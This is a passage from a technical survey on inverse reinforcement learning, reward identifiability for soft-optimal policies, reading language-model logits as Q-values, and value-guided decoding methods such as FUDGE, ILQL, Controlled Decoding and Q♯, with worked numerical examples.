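Behavioral cloning treats each demonstrated choice as a separate example and ignores where the choice leads. IQ-Learn's penalty contains V(s′), so it links each state to the next. Setting γ to 0 removes this link. In a CartPole experiment with that setting, training became unstable and the learner's returns decayed.

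A small example shows how this link can help. An episode lasts 100 steps. The first action leads with equal probability to a good state or to a second state, from which only one particular action leads back. The only demonstration reaches the good state and never visits the second. Cloning therefore has no data for the second state, learns the wrong action there, and scores 54 on average. IQ-Learn, which can try actions in the environment, scores the full 100.

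Access to the environment made a large difference in another test, where LunarLander started in a corner that the demonstrations never covered. The lander typically flew off the screen when trained offline, but with access to the environment it learned to move back to the center and then land.

### Fixed rewards and terminal states

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) had already introduced a simpler way to use transitions. It runs soft Q-learning with a reward of +1 for every demonstrated step and 0 for every step the learner takes itself, and each training batch is half demonstrated steps and half the learner's own. The soft Bellman equation passes the value of demonstrated steps back to the states that lead to them, so a learner that has strayed from the demonstrations has an incentive to return. Across seven games and robot tasks, SQIL outperformed cloning and was competitive with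 GAIL. However, the learner's own steps earn 0 even when they match the expert's, so the average reward for expert-like behavior falls as the learner improves. Garg and colleagues argue that this can make training unstable near the end.

Reddy and colleagues motivated SQIL by arguing that cloning does not generally yield a valid soft Q-function, meaning one that satisfies the soft Bellman equation for some reward. Taken literally, this conflicts with the one-to-one map, which gives a reward for any bounded Q-function. Their practical objection still holds, because cloning leaves the Q-values arbitrary in states outside the demonstrations, so the corresponding rewards are arbitrary too.

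Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, examined a gap between IQ-Learn's theory and its code. The theory penalizes rewards only on the expert's data. If the learner takes an action 100 times as often as the expert, the χ² formula with c = 1 gives a reward of −198, and there is no lower limit. For continuous control, Garg and colleagues had stabilized training by penalizing rewards on the learner's data as well. Al-Hafez and colleagues showed that this measures the expert's distance from an equal mixture of expert and learner. With their constants, the best reward becomes

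r(s,a) = 2 (ρ_E − ρ) / (ρ_E + ρ),

which always lies between −2 and 2. The objective then amounts to fitting a reward of 2 on expert steps and −2 on learner steps, much as SQIL does with 1 and 0. But the penalty now depends on the policy, so the softmax of Q no longer solves the inner problem exactly. LS-IQ trains an additional network to correct the policy update.

LS-IQ also changes the treatment of absorbing states, such as the state after a walking robot falls. Imitation methods often assign these states a reward of zero. The learner then benefits from falling early if other rewards are mostly negative, or from merely staying upright if they are mostly positive. For example, if a fallen robot should receive −2 at every later step and γ = 0.99, the fallen state should have a value of −200, so giving it a value of 0 makes falling far too attractive. LS-IQ instead learns the values of absorbing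 states, and it outperformed earlier methods most clearly on tasks that contain them.

### Rewards from diffusion policies

*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) applies the same inverse reasoning to *diffusion policies*, which robots use to generate continuous actions by gradually removing noise. These policies learn the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action, which points toward more probable actions. For a soft-optimal expert, α times this gradient equals the gradient of Q, because V does not depend on the action. The paper states this as a theorem and notes that it recovers Q up to terms that depend only on the state.

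*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the relation into an algorithm that fits a Q-function to the gradients, estimates V, infers an offset for each state, and then computes the reward from the soft Bellman equation. On four sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, the algorithm matched or beat earlier methods at recovering rewards and usually trained two to three times as fast as the fastest of them. The gradient relation is exact only as the noise approaches zero, because at higher noise levels the network models a blurred version of the expert's policy. The offsets are the unknown levels described earlier, so inferring them requires assumptions beyond the demonstrated choices.

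## Every full-support policy is optimal for some reward

Inverse methods such as IQ-Learn assume that the expert is soft-optimal for some reward. This assumption always holds if the expert gives every action a probability above zero.

### The proof

Take any full-support policy π and any α above zero, and set

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s).

Suppose the soft value is zero in every state. Then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × 0 = α log π(a|s), and

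V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) = α log Σ π(a|s) = α log 1 = 0,

which agrees with the supposition. The soft-optimal policy is exp((Q − V)/α), and this is π. Since the soft Bellman equation has only one bounded solution for γ below 1, and only one for episodes of limited length, no other policy competes with π.

The same reward can be understood as a penalty for departing from π. In the derivation of the softmax, an agent that followed some other policy p achieved V(s) − α KL(p‖π). Here V is zero, so the agent achieves −α KL(p‖π), which is highest when p equals π.

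*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a more general version for γ below 1. For any function v(s), exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with v as its soft value. When v = 0, that reward is the log-probability of each action under π.

The proof does not depend on how the policy was produced. A thermostat that flips a fair coin is soft-optimal for a reward of −0.69 for either action. A neural network with random, untrained weights is soft-optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability it gives each action. A bad controller is also soft-optimal for some reward. If a good controller turns the heater on in a cold room with probability 0.88, swapping its two logits produces one that leaves the heater off with probability 0.88. The new controller is soft-optimal for a reward of −0.13 for "off" and −2.13 for "on".

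In ordinary reinforcement learning, every policy is also optimal for some reward, because all policies earn the same return when the reward is zero everywhere. A full-support policy is optimal in this setting only if all actions tie in every state, which requires a zero reward, up to shaping. The entropy bonus breaks these ties, so each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy, and different policies need different rewards. The soft reading therefore preserves all the information in the policy, though so far it only expresses the action probabilities as logarithms.

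### Three rewards for one two-token model

In this example, a model writes responses of exactly two tokens, each A or B. The first token is A with probability 0.8. The second token is A with probability 0.5 after A, and with probability 0.9 after B. The responses AA, AB, BA and BB therefore have probabilities 0.40, 0.40, 0.18 and 0.02. The table gives three token-level rewards for which this model is soft-optimal, with α = 1 and γ = 1. The totals come from unrounded figures.

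| | Log-probabilities | All reward at the last token | Shift of 5 after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token A | −0.22 | 0 | −5.22 |
| First token B | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| A after A | −0.69 | −0.92 | 4.31 |
| B after A | −0.69 | −0.92 | 4.31 |
| A after B | −0.11 | −1.71 | −0.11 |
| B after B | −2.30 | −3.91 | −2.30 |
| **Total for AA** | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| **Total for AB** | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
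| **Total for BA** | −1.71 | −1.71 | −1.71 |
| **Total for BB** | −3.91 | −3.91 | −3.91 |

The third reward comes from adding 5 to both logits in the state after A. The second token ends the text, so its reward equals its Q-value and rises by 5. The soft value of the state after A rises from 0 to 5. The reward for starting with A is its Q-value minus that soft value, so it falls by 5.

The three rewards give very different accounts of what the model "wants". Starting with A is better than starting with B under the first reward, makes no immediate difference under the second, and sacrifices immediate reward for later reward under the third. Yet the four totals are the same under all three. Adding 3 to both logits in the starting state would raise all four totals by 3 without changing the model's behavior.

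The totals agree because shaping terms cancel along a response. So for text with γ = 1, reading logits as Q-values determines a response's return as α log p(response | prompt) plus a constant for the prompt. This leaves open how the return is divided among tokens, and whether an answer to one prompt is worth more than an answer to another. If a model assigns probability 0.02 to a fluent falsehood and 0.01 to the correct answer, the falsehood has the higher return under every compatible reward.

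Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards and Q-functions match one-to-one in the token-level process. The three columns correspond to three different Q-functions with the same softmax, so this result does not help to choose among them.

### Truncated sampling and changed temperatures

When generating text, developers often discard the tokens that the model's softmax makes unlikely and rescale the probabilities of the rest. A discarded token has a log-probability of minus infinity, so no finite reward reproduces the resulting policy. One fix is to treat the discarded tokens as unavailable. The policy then has full support over the remaining tokens, and the proof applies again.

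However, the new policy generally needs a new reward. Van der Laan and colleagues analyze an agent that keeps its reward but loses some of its options, and such an agent replans. Suppose a sampler drops every token with a probability below 0.15. In the two-token model, this removes only B after B, and the sampler still starts with A with probability 0.8. For an agent whose reward is the original log-probabilities, losing that option would lower the soft value of the state after B from 0 to log 0.9. The agent would therefore start with A with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.82.

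Changing the sampling temperature has a similar effect. Halving it squares each token's probability and rescales, so the chance of starting with A rises from 0.80 to 0.94. An agent that kept the original log-probabilities as its reward and halved its α would instead square the probabilities of complete responses and rescale, so it would start with A with probability 0.91. The low-temperature sampler is also soft-optimal, but for a different reward. Any reward read from a model therefore depends on both the model and how it is sampled.

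### Evidence from a second environment

How much the remaining freedom matters depends on what the reward is used for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose a general test. The data are sufficient for a task if every reward that would have produced them leads to the same result.

Skalse and colleagues prove that soft-optimal behavior determines the reward only up to shaping. If rewards may also depend on the next state, the behavior doesn't determine how an action's reward is divided among the possible next states, as long as the average stays the same. Neither ambiguity changes which policies are optimal in the original environment. The second removes any such guarantee in a new environment, because wherever the transitions differ, for any choice of average rewards for the actions, some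 compatible reward function produces them. They point out that this result relies on rewards that depend on the next state. In text, the current state and the token already determine the next state, so only the shaping ambiguity remains.

Observing the same agent in a second environment can also remove the shaping. In the two-state bus problem, three different rewards fitted a manager who replaced 10% of fresh engines and 50% of worn ones, with γ = 0.5. Suppose the manager also runs engines that stay fresh when kept, and replaces 4.7% of them. Keeping and replacing both lead to a fresh engine, so later values cancel, and the immediate rewards must differ by log(0.953/0.047) = 3.0. In the original environment, the Q-values of the same two actions for a fresh engine differ by only log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. The 0.8 gap is the discounted difference in value between a fresh engine and a worn one, so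 the undiscounted difference is 1.6. Of the three rewards, only the one in which replacement costs 2 predicts the 4.7%, while the others predict 13% and 10%.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two agents that share a reward but face different transitions or have different discount factors. For each agent, we can write the reward in terms of the agent's policy and its unknown soft values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for every state and action, with two unknowns per state. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a single constant.

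The method fails if one shaping function changes the reward in the first environment exactly as another does in the second, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. It also needs correct discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that with wrong ones, the rewards that reproduce the experts' behavior may not include the true reward. With many experts, though, only a small set of discount factors fits any reward at all, so a wrong guess is easier to detect.

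A second discount factor would also distinguish the three rewards for the two-token model. An agent with γ = 0 chooses its first token on immediate reward alone, so it would choose A first with probability 0.80 under the first reward, 0.50 under the second and 0.03 under the third. But a language model gives us only one policy in one environment, and nobody has a second model that is known to share its reward but discount the future differently.

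Cao and colleagues also examine a single agent with a deadline. If the reward stays the same over time, changes in the agent's behavior as the deadline approaches can reveal it. This requires that the agent be able to reach every state at some common time. Text cannot satisfy this condition, since a three-token prefix can only occur after three tokens.

Preference data can also help identify the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of complete episodes leave some shaping undetermined, but noisy comparisons of arbitrary fragments determine the reward of every possible step. The noise is useful because how often a judge makes mistakes depends on how far apart two rewards are. A judge who compared the opening tokens A and B by the reward earned so far would prefer A with probability 0.80, 0.50 or 0.03, the same as the γ = 0 agent. In practice, people may judge an unfinished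 text by how promising it looks, in which case their comparisons would also include expected later reward.

### Many agents in one environment

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan et al., 2026) studies many agents with different rewards in the same environment. In one example, a city wants to predict how commuters will reroute when a train line closes. Each commuter visits only a few states, so there is little data on any one commuter. The method represents every agent's logits as a weighted mixture of a small number of shared functions, so data from agents who visited a state helps predict what agents who never visited it would do there.

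The shared functions also save computation, because the slow step from logits to rewards runs once per function instead of once per agent. In the experiments, running time grew as the number of agents to the power 0.21, or about 16% per doubling. With 128 agents, the method was up to 13 times as fast as one that treats each agent separately. Part of the saving comes from skipping the exact normalization of the logits, an approximation that had little or no effect on the recovered rewards.

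Pooling makes up for missing observations but does not resolve the shaping ambiguity, because each additional agent has its own reward, which adds another unknown number for every state. Tran and colleagues therefore assume that they know the average reward in each state under a fixed reference policy, and that this average is the same for all agents.

### Simplicity does not separate rewards from irrationality

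All these results assume soft-optimality. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption and ask whether an observer can infer a person's reward and rationality together. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, any function that turns rewards into policies. A planner can be rational, biased or perverse. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's behavior if the planner turns that reward into the observed policy.

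Every reward is compatible with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates a pair, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three absurd pairs:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero;
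- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Adding a few instructions that run the planner on the reward turns any program for a compatible pair into a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs, so the absurd pairs are always nearly as short as the shortest compatible pair. Similarly, reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner's response to it takes only a few instructions, so a person's true reward and its negative are about equally simple. The reward α log π closely resembles the second absurd pair, since it also consists of the policy plus one short instruction.

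Their poker example shows how opposite rewards can explain the same act. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think she probably has the better hand, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think he has the better hand, based on his confident manner.

Observing the person in more environments removes the ambiguity due to shaping, but not this ambiguity, because a planner can be perverse in all of them.

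The argument has two gaps. First, program length depends on the programming language, and some contrived language could encode the correct pair as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann can only exclude such languages as unreasonable. Second, they prove that the absurd pairs are among the simplest, but only conjecture that the correct pair is more complex. Their support for this conjecture is qualitative. For example, a full account of human bias would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds.

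A critic could reply that if a planner and a reward generate someone's behavior, the shortest program for the behavior may contain both as parts. The absurd pairs would then be short only because they wrap that program, and an observer could learn the reward from the program's internal structure, even though not from its length. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point about Alice. An observer could tell from her decision procedure whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, if the observer knows what the procedure's internal variables stand for.

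They also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this does not exclude the planner that ignores the reward, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. They conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake, and that behavior alone cannot supply these. People often agree about one another's motives, so they presumably share some such assumptions. Treating a language model as soft-optimal is also such an assumption, because it fixes the planner in advance.

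### Testing a restricted set of goals

Another way to give the idea content is to limit the goals under consideration and measure how well they predict behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. For a given utility function, which plays the role of the reward, the measure uses the soft-optimal policy at the temperature that best predicts the observed choices. The score is the average log-probability that this policy gives to the choices, minus their average log-probability under uniformly random choice.

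In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. At a temperature of 1.44, the soft-optimal policy also moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the definition allows negative temperatures.

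Rescaling the utility does not change the score, since the best temperature rescales with it. The score is zero for any utility that the agent's choices cannot affect. If the goal is unknown, the definition uses the highest score over a class of utilities. The class must be limited, because otherwise every policy would fit some utility. MacDermott and colleagues limit it by letting utility depend only on selected variables, such as the states reached, and not on the actions. Another option is to penalize complicated utilities.

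They tested the measure in a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell toward zero for both the true reward and the best utility a neural network could find. When they enlarged the goal area, the score for the true reward fell even though the agent still acted optimally. An easy goal is weaker evidence of purpose because more policies achieve it. The score for the neural network's utility stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower utility described that behavior well.

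MacDermott and colleagues remark that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very insightful. In the two-token model, if utility can be any function of the response, the log-likelihood fits perfectly, and the score of 0.27 is just the gap between the entropy of uniformly random responses (1.39) and that of the model's own responses (1.12). A narrower hypothesis about utility can fit poorly. If utility counts the number of As, the best soft-optimal policy writes A with probability 0.69 at each position, and the score is 0.15. If utility depends only on whether the response ends in A, the score is 0.01. Counting As therefore accounts for more than half of the model's departure from randomness, and the final letter accounts for almost none of it.

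The score also depends on the situations in which someone observes the agent. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if a single difference in their choices at the start leads them to different states. A low score is weak evidence that an agent has no goal, because the goal may concern a variable that nobody measured. MacDermott and colleagues plan to extend the measure to utilities that depend on a neural network's internal activations, which would use evidence beyond the network's behavior.

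## Adding learned values to a language model's logits, 2021 to 2026

Inverse methods infer a reward from behavior. Developers often already have a reward, such as whether an answer is correct or how helpful a reply seems, and want a trained language model to write text that scores higher. They can retrain the model, or they can use *value-guided decoding*, which adds estimates of future reward to the logits during generation and leaves the weights unchanged.

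### The exact rule

Let R be the reward for a complete response and π_ref the unmodified reference model. Lambert shows that the solution to the KL-regularized objective gives each response y to prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(R/β). A language model generates one token at a time, so we need the next-token probabilities that this solution implies.

Let s be the text so far and a a candidate for the next token. The probability of a is the total weight of all responses that begin with s followed by a, divided by the total weight of all responses that begin with s. The reference probability of s itself cancels, which leaves

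π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · E[exp(R/β) | s,a] / E[exp(R/β) | s].

Both expectations run over the ways the reference model might finish the text. Now define

Q*(s,a) = β log E[exp(R/β) | s,a] and V*(s) = β log E[exp(R/β) | s].

Taking logarithms gives

log π*(a|s) = log π_ref(a|s) + Q*(s,a)/β − V*(s)/β.

V* is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels in the softmax, and adding Q*(s,a)/β to the reference model's logits gives the best policy. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) give a compact version of this derivation in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. The formula for Q* holds only when transitions are deterministic, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Q♯*, but text generation meets that condition.

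One can estimate Q* by having the reference model finish the text many times, averaging exp(R/β) over the results, and taking β times the log of that average. This avoids solving the soft Bellman equation backward from the end. Suppose the reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1. If the reference model finishes a partial answer correctly 30 times out of 100, the estimate is log(0.3e + 0.7) = 0.42.

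In the soft-optimal reading of KL-penalized training, the guided model's soft Q-function is β log π_ref(a|s) + Q*(s,a). The first term comes from the reference model's logits, but the second depends on the reward R, which the developer chooses. A developer who wants longer replies and one who wants shorter replies can start with the same logits, but they need to add opposite values to them. The reference model's logits therefore do not include the value of an outside reward. The model's continuations help determine that value, but a developer has to generate and score them, or train a network to predict the result.

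### Average values and soft values

The average reward of the reference model's continuations, E[R | s,a], is easier to learn than Q*, and several methods add it to the logits instead. The two differ whenever the outcome after a token is uncertain.

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives tokens A and B equal probability. After A, the reward is 0 or 4 with even odds, depending on the next token. After B, it is always 2.5. The average values are 2 and 2.5, so adding them to the logits gives A a probability of 0.38. The soft value of A is log(½e⁰ + ½e⁴) = 3.33, and that of B is still 2.5. Adding the soft values instead gives A the optimal probability, 0.70.

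The average gives the two outcomes after A equal weight, but the guided model also chooses the next token and gets the reward of 4 with probability 0.98. Its expected reward is therefore 3.93, or 3.33 after subtracting the KL divergence of 0.60. Choosing A with probability 0.38 lowers the whole objective from 3.00 to 2.78.

The strength of the penalty, β, determines how much this matters. At β = 10, the guided model can steer only a little, and the soft value of A is 2.20, close to the average. As β approaches zero, the soft value approaches 4.

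Zhou and colleagues prove that guiding a model by average rewards can make it choose the worse action every time. In their example, going left always earns 0.1. Going right earns 1 if the model then takes a branch to which the reference model gives probability 0.05, and 0 otherwise. Under the reference model, going left therefore earns 0.1 on average and going right earns 0.05. As β shrinks, guidance by averages always goes left and earns 0.1, while the exact rule goes right, takes the rare branch and earns 1.

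They also state that the average rule ends up further from the reference model if that model rarely goes left, but they compare only the first choice. Taking the rare branch adds log 20, or 3.0, to the exact rule's divergence. Over complete responses, the average rule ends up further from the reference model only if that model goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right.

### Attribute classifiers and offline Q-learning

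An early method learned neither kind of value under that name. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted text with a chosen attribute, such as formality. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token given that the finished text will have the attribute is proportional to

π_ref(a|s) · P(attribute | s,a).

FUDGE trains a classifier on unfinished texts, each labeled by whether the finished version had a desired attribute. During generation, it adds the log of the classifier's probability to the reference model's logits. This solves one extreme case of the KL-regularized problem, although Zhou and colleagues write that FUDGE does not solve that problem. In this case, the reward is 0 for text with the attribute and minus infinity otherwise, so exp(R/β) is 1 or 0, and Q*/β is exactly log P(attribute | s,a).

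Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry. Given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, GPT2-Medium had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the meter and ended a sentence. Three classifiers, one per requirement, learned from 10 million samples of the model's own text, which contained almost no correct couplets. The unguided model never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. In one line that had to rhyme with "fear", the guided model could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. The text became less fluent, with perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, rising from 44 to 71.

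The same test included PPLM, an earlier method whose small predictors read the model's last hidden layer, the internal state from which the model computes its logits. PPLM never produced a correct couplet. Its predictors of meter and rhyme were very poor, while FUDGE's classifiers, which read the text itself, worked well. Yang and Klein suspect that information about meter and rhyme is hard to extract from the last layer.

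*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) addresses data in which the best behavior is rare. Suppose most film reviews that begin "The movie was" are positive and most that begin "The movie wasn't" are negative, but the most positive reviews begin "The movie wasn't". An average over the data favors "was", but a method that also improves the later choices can learn that "wasn't" leads to the best reviews.

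ILQL learns Q and V from a fixed set of texts with rewards. It trains Q to equal the reward plus the next state's V, as in ordinary Q-learning. It fits V to an upper *expectile* of Q, a statistic that moves from the average toward the maximum as its level rises. It then adds a multiple of Q − V to the logits of a model fine-tuned on the same texts. For a reward of 0 or 4 with even odds, the expectile at level τ is 4τ. A level of 0.83 would reproduce the soft value of 3.33, but other outcomes would need other levels. If the maximum were used instead, the model would choose A with probability 0.82, because the maximum leaves out the penalty for steering.

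A full-support policy can pick tokens that never occur in the data, and the learned Q-values for those tokens can be badly wrong. ILQL therefore trains the Q-values with a small additional next-token loss, which lowers them for tokens that do not appear in the data.

In one experiment, GPT-2 small asked questions about a hidden image and lost a point for every turn until a separate model could identify the image. ILQL scored −5.21, about the same as plain fine-tuning at −5.25, because the human dialogues were already nearly optimal for this reward. Snell and colleagues then added a penalty for questions that drew a "yes" or "no". Fine-tuning fell to −10.85, and fine-tuning on only the best dialogues reached −7.48. A method that learned the value of the behavior in the data reached −5.91, and ILQL reached −5.57. Most of the gain over fine-tuning came from using learned values at all, and ILQL's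 extra steps of improvement added a little more. Those steps mattered more when the models were trained on real upvotes to write Reddit comments, where ILQL scored 9.83 out of 10 and the simpler value method scored 6.23.

### Controlled Decoding and value-augmented sampling

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) connected guidance to the KL-regularized objective in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. They trained a *prefix scorer*, a network that predicts the average final reward if the reference model continues from a given prefix. One version learns directly from the rewards of sampled continuations. The other, CD-Q, trains each prefix's score to match the average of the scores one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities.

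The scorer can guide generation in two ways. *Token-wise* guidance adds the scores to the logits. *Block-wise* guidance samples K continuations (of 32 tokens, for example) from the reference model, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. It works like *best-of-K*, which samples K complete responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, but it selects after each block.

The first test used reply length as the reward, which avoids doubt about whether the reward is good. The reference model and scorer were small versions of Google's PaLM 2. At a given KL divergence, token-wise guidance produced longer replies than retraining the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or with DPO, which trains directly on preferences. Block-wise CD-Q did better still, and with six samples per block it matched best-of-50.

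Guidance worked less well when the reward was for helpfulness and harmlessness. Token-wise guidance was only slightly better than the retrained models, while block-wise guidance was clearly better than them but worse than best-of-K. This was partly due to the scorer, whose rankings of complete responses matched human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it was meant to predict. Block-wise guidance may tolerate such errors better because it only ranks passages that the reference model wrote, but larger blocks also worked better than smaller ones.

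Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar token-wise method in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. They train a separate value network on the reference model's responses, using a mixture of final rewards and the network's own later predictions as training targets. With 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, GPT-4 preferred the method's summaries to PPO's 60% of the time. It rated them about equal to summaries from best-of-128, which needed at least six times as much computation.

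The method also works with models whose weights are private, as long as the provider reveals some token probabilities. Han and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter value network to rescore GPT-3.5's five most likely next tokens as it wrote calls to a home-search tool. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 63% to 85%.

The average-value rule solves a narrow version of the KL-regularized problem, in which the agent chooses one token and the reference model writes the rest. Mudgal and colleagues state their theorem for this version and note that it is more restrictive than the response-level problem. Han and colleagues incorrectly present the rule as the solution for complete responses. In practice both methods apply the rule at every token, so the value used to choose each token doesn't account for the steering of later tokens.

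Average values have one advantage over soft values, which is that they can be added. If a developer wants a weighted sum of two rewards, the correct average value is the same weighted sum of two separately learned average values. This is not generally true of soft values. Suppose one reward is 0 or 4 with equal probability, and another is always 4 minus the first, so their sum is always 4. The two averages also add to 4, but with β = 1 the two soft values add to 6.65. Han and colleagues added average values for three summary-quality rewards and outperformed both a PPO model trained on the sum of the rewards and an average of the weights of three PPO models.

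### Accounting for later guidance

One way to account for later guidance is to sample continuations from a model already trained for the reward. In *Transfer Q*, Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let a model already trained on preferences finish the text after each candidate token, and use the average reward of the completions as the token's value. They also extend the method to models trained for a different reward. They report up to 1.45 times the average reward of Controlled Decoding.

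In the example with A and B, a perfectly trained model would reach the reward of 4 after A with probability 0.98, so this method would value A at 3.93. That is higher than the soft value because it omits the 0.60 penalty for steering away from the original model. The method then adds this value to the trained model's logits, which already favor A. With a weight of 1, it would choose A with probability 0.91, compared with 0.70 for the exact rule. This suits a developer who wants more reward than the trained model earns and accepts a larger departure from the original model.

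Q♯, the method of Zhou and colleagues, estimates the soft value itself. It trains a network to predict the whole distribution of rewards that the reference model would earn from each point, and then computes Q* from that distribution. The same network therefore works for any β. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the distribution has only one unknown, the probability p of success, and

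Q* = β log(p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Zhou and colleagues used β = 0.1, at which the exact rule multiplies each token's probability by roughly p, much as FUDGE does, unless p is tiny. If one token leads to a correct answer half the time and another 5% of the time, the exact rule favors the first by a factor of 10, while guidance by averages favors it by e^4.5, or about 90. When success is rare, guidance by averages favors the better token too little. For success rates of 1% and 0.1%, the exact rule favors the better token by a factor of 9.6, and guidance by averages favors it by a factor of only 1.09.

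The experiments used 8-billion-parameter Llama models guided by a 1-billion-parameter network. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic problems, and MATH contains high-school competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly with one sample each and the KL divergence from the reference model.

| Reference model and test | Unguided | Average values | Q♯ | KL, average values | KL, Q♯ |
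|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Using soft values instead of averages raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, but the divergence was between a third and a half of what averages produced. This fits the calculation above, in which averages exaggerate the differences between moderately promising tokens.

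A 1-billion-parameter network also raised the MATH accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. The older 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gained only about a point. When its answer was the most common one among eight samples, the larger network lowered its accuracy from 55.6% to 55.3%.

The choice between averages and soft values made little difference in another test, where models based on GPT-2 had to find a path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Next-token training had taught the models to pick a branch at random and follow it. REINFORCE and a variant of DPO, which both update the model's weights, failed to correct this. Guidance by either kind of value brought accuracy close to 100%, perhaps because only one branch leads to the goal and both kinds of value identify it.

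### One correction for every position

Cohen and colleagues asked how much guidance would remain if the values added to the logits could not depend on the prefix. Many providers let users submit a fixed list of numbers, one per token, to add to the logits at every step. Such a list reproduces the exact rule only if Q*(s,a)/β is the sum of a term that depends only on the token and a term that depends only on the prefix.

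The method estimates the list by sampling complete responses from the unmodified model and scoring them. Each time a token appears at a sampled position, the method records exp(R/β) divided by the probability the model gave that token. The average of these records is an unbiased estimate of the token's exponentiated value across contexts, but it is noisy for rare tokens.

For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the list raised accuracy on MATH from 30.3% to 33.1%. The unguided score is lower than in the Q♯ experiments, which used different prompts, different sampling and a 500-problem subset, so the two gains can't be compared directly. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but this is a difference of only three answers out of 45.

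The learned list favored mathematical formatting, digits, and tokens that signal a complete answer, and it discouraged tutorial-style digressions. A second list, trained to shorten responses, cut Llama's average response from 941 tokens to 864, while reinforcement learning that changed the model's weights cut it to 466. A fixed list can capture the part of a token's value that is the same in every context, as with a marker that ends a finished answer, but it can't express whether "7" is the right next digit, because that depends on the problem.

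### Costs and errors

A network that scores one prefix at a time has to evaluate every possible next token, which could mean tens of thousands of evaluations per step. FUDGE considers only the reference model's 200 most likely tokens. Han and colleagues score as few as 20 and give the rest the average of those scores. Zhou and colleagues found that scoring 20 worked about as well as scoring the whole vocabulary, and they process all 20 in one pass. A network that outputs values for every token at once is simpler to run, but it was about one point less accurate in their validation tests.

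Han and colleagues roughly estimate that guiding a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter network and 20 candidates takes about four times the computation of unguided generation. Best-of-128 with a 1-billion-parameter reward model takes about 146 times. ILQL roughly doubles training time compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

Errors in the values have a larger effect when β is small. At β = 0.1, overestimating one token's value by 0.2 multiplies its odds by 7.4. Guidance also favors tokens whose values the network overestimates, and these can lead to prefixes absent from its training data. In Han and colleagues' tests, tripling the training data reduced the network's squared error from 0.85 to 0.68 and raised the average reward from 0.29 to 0.41.

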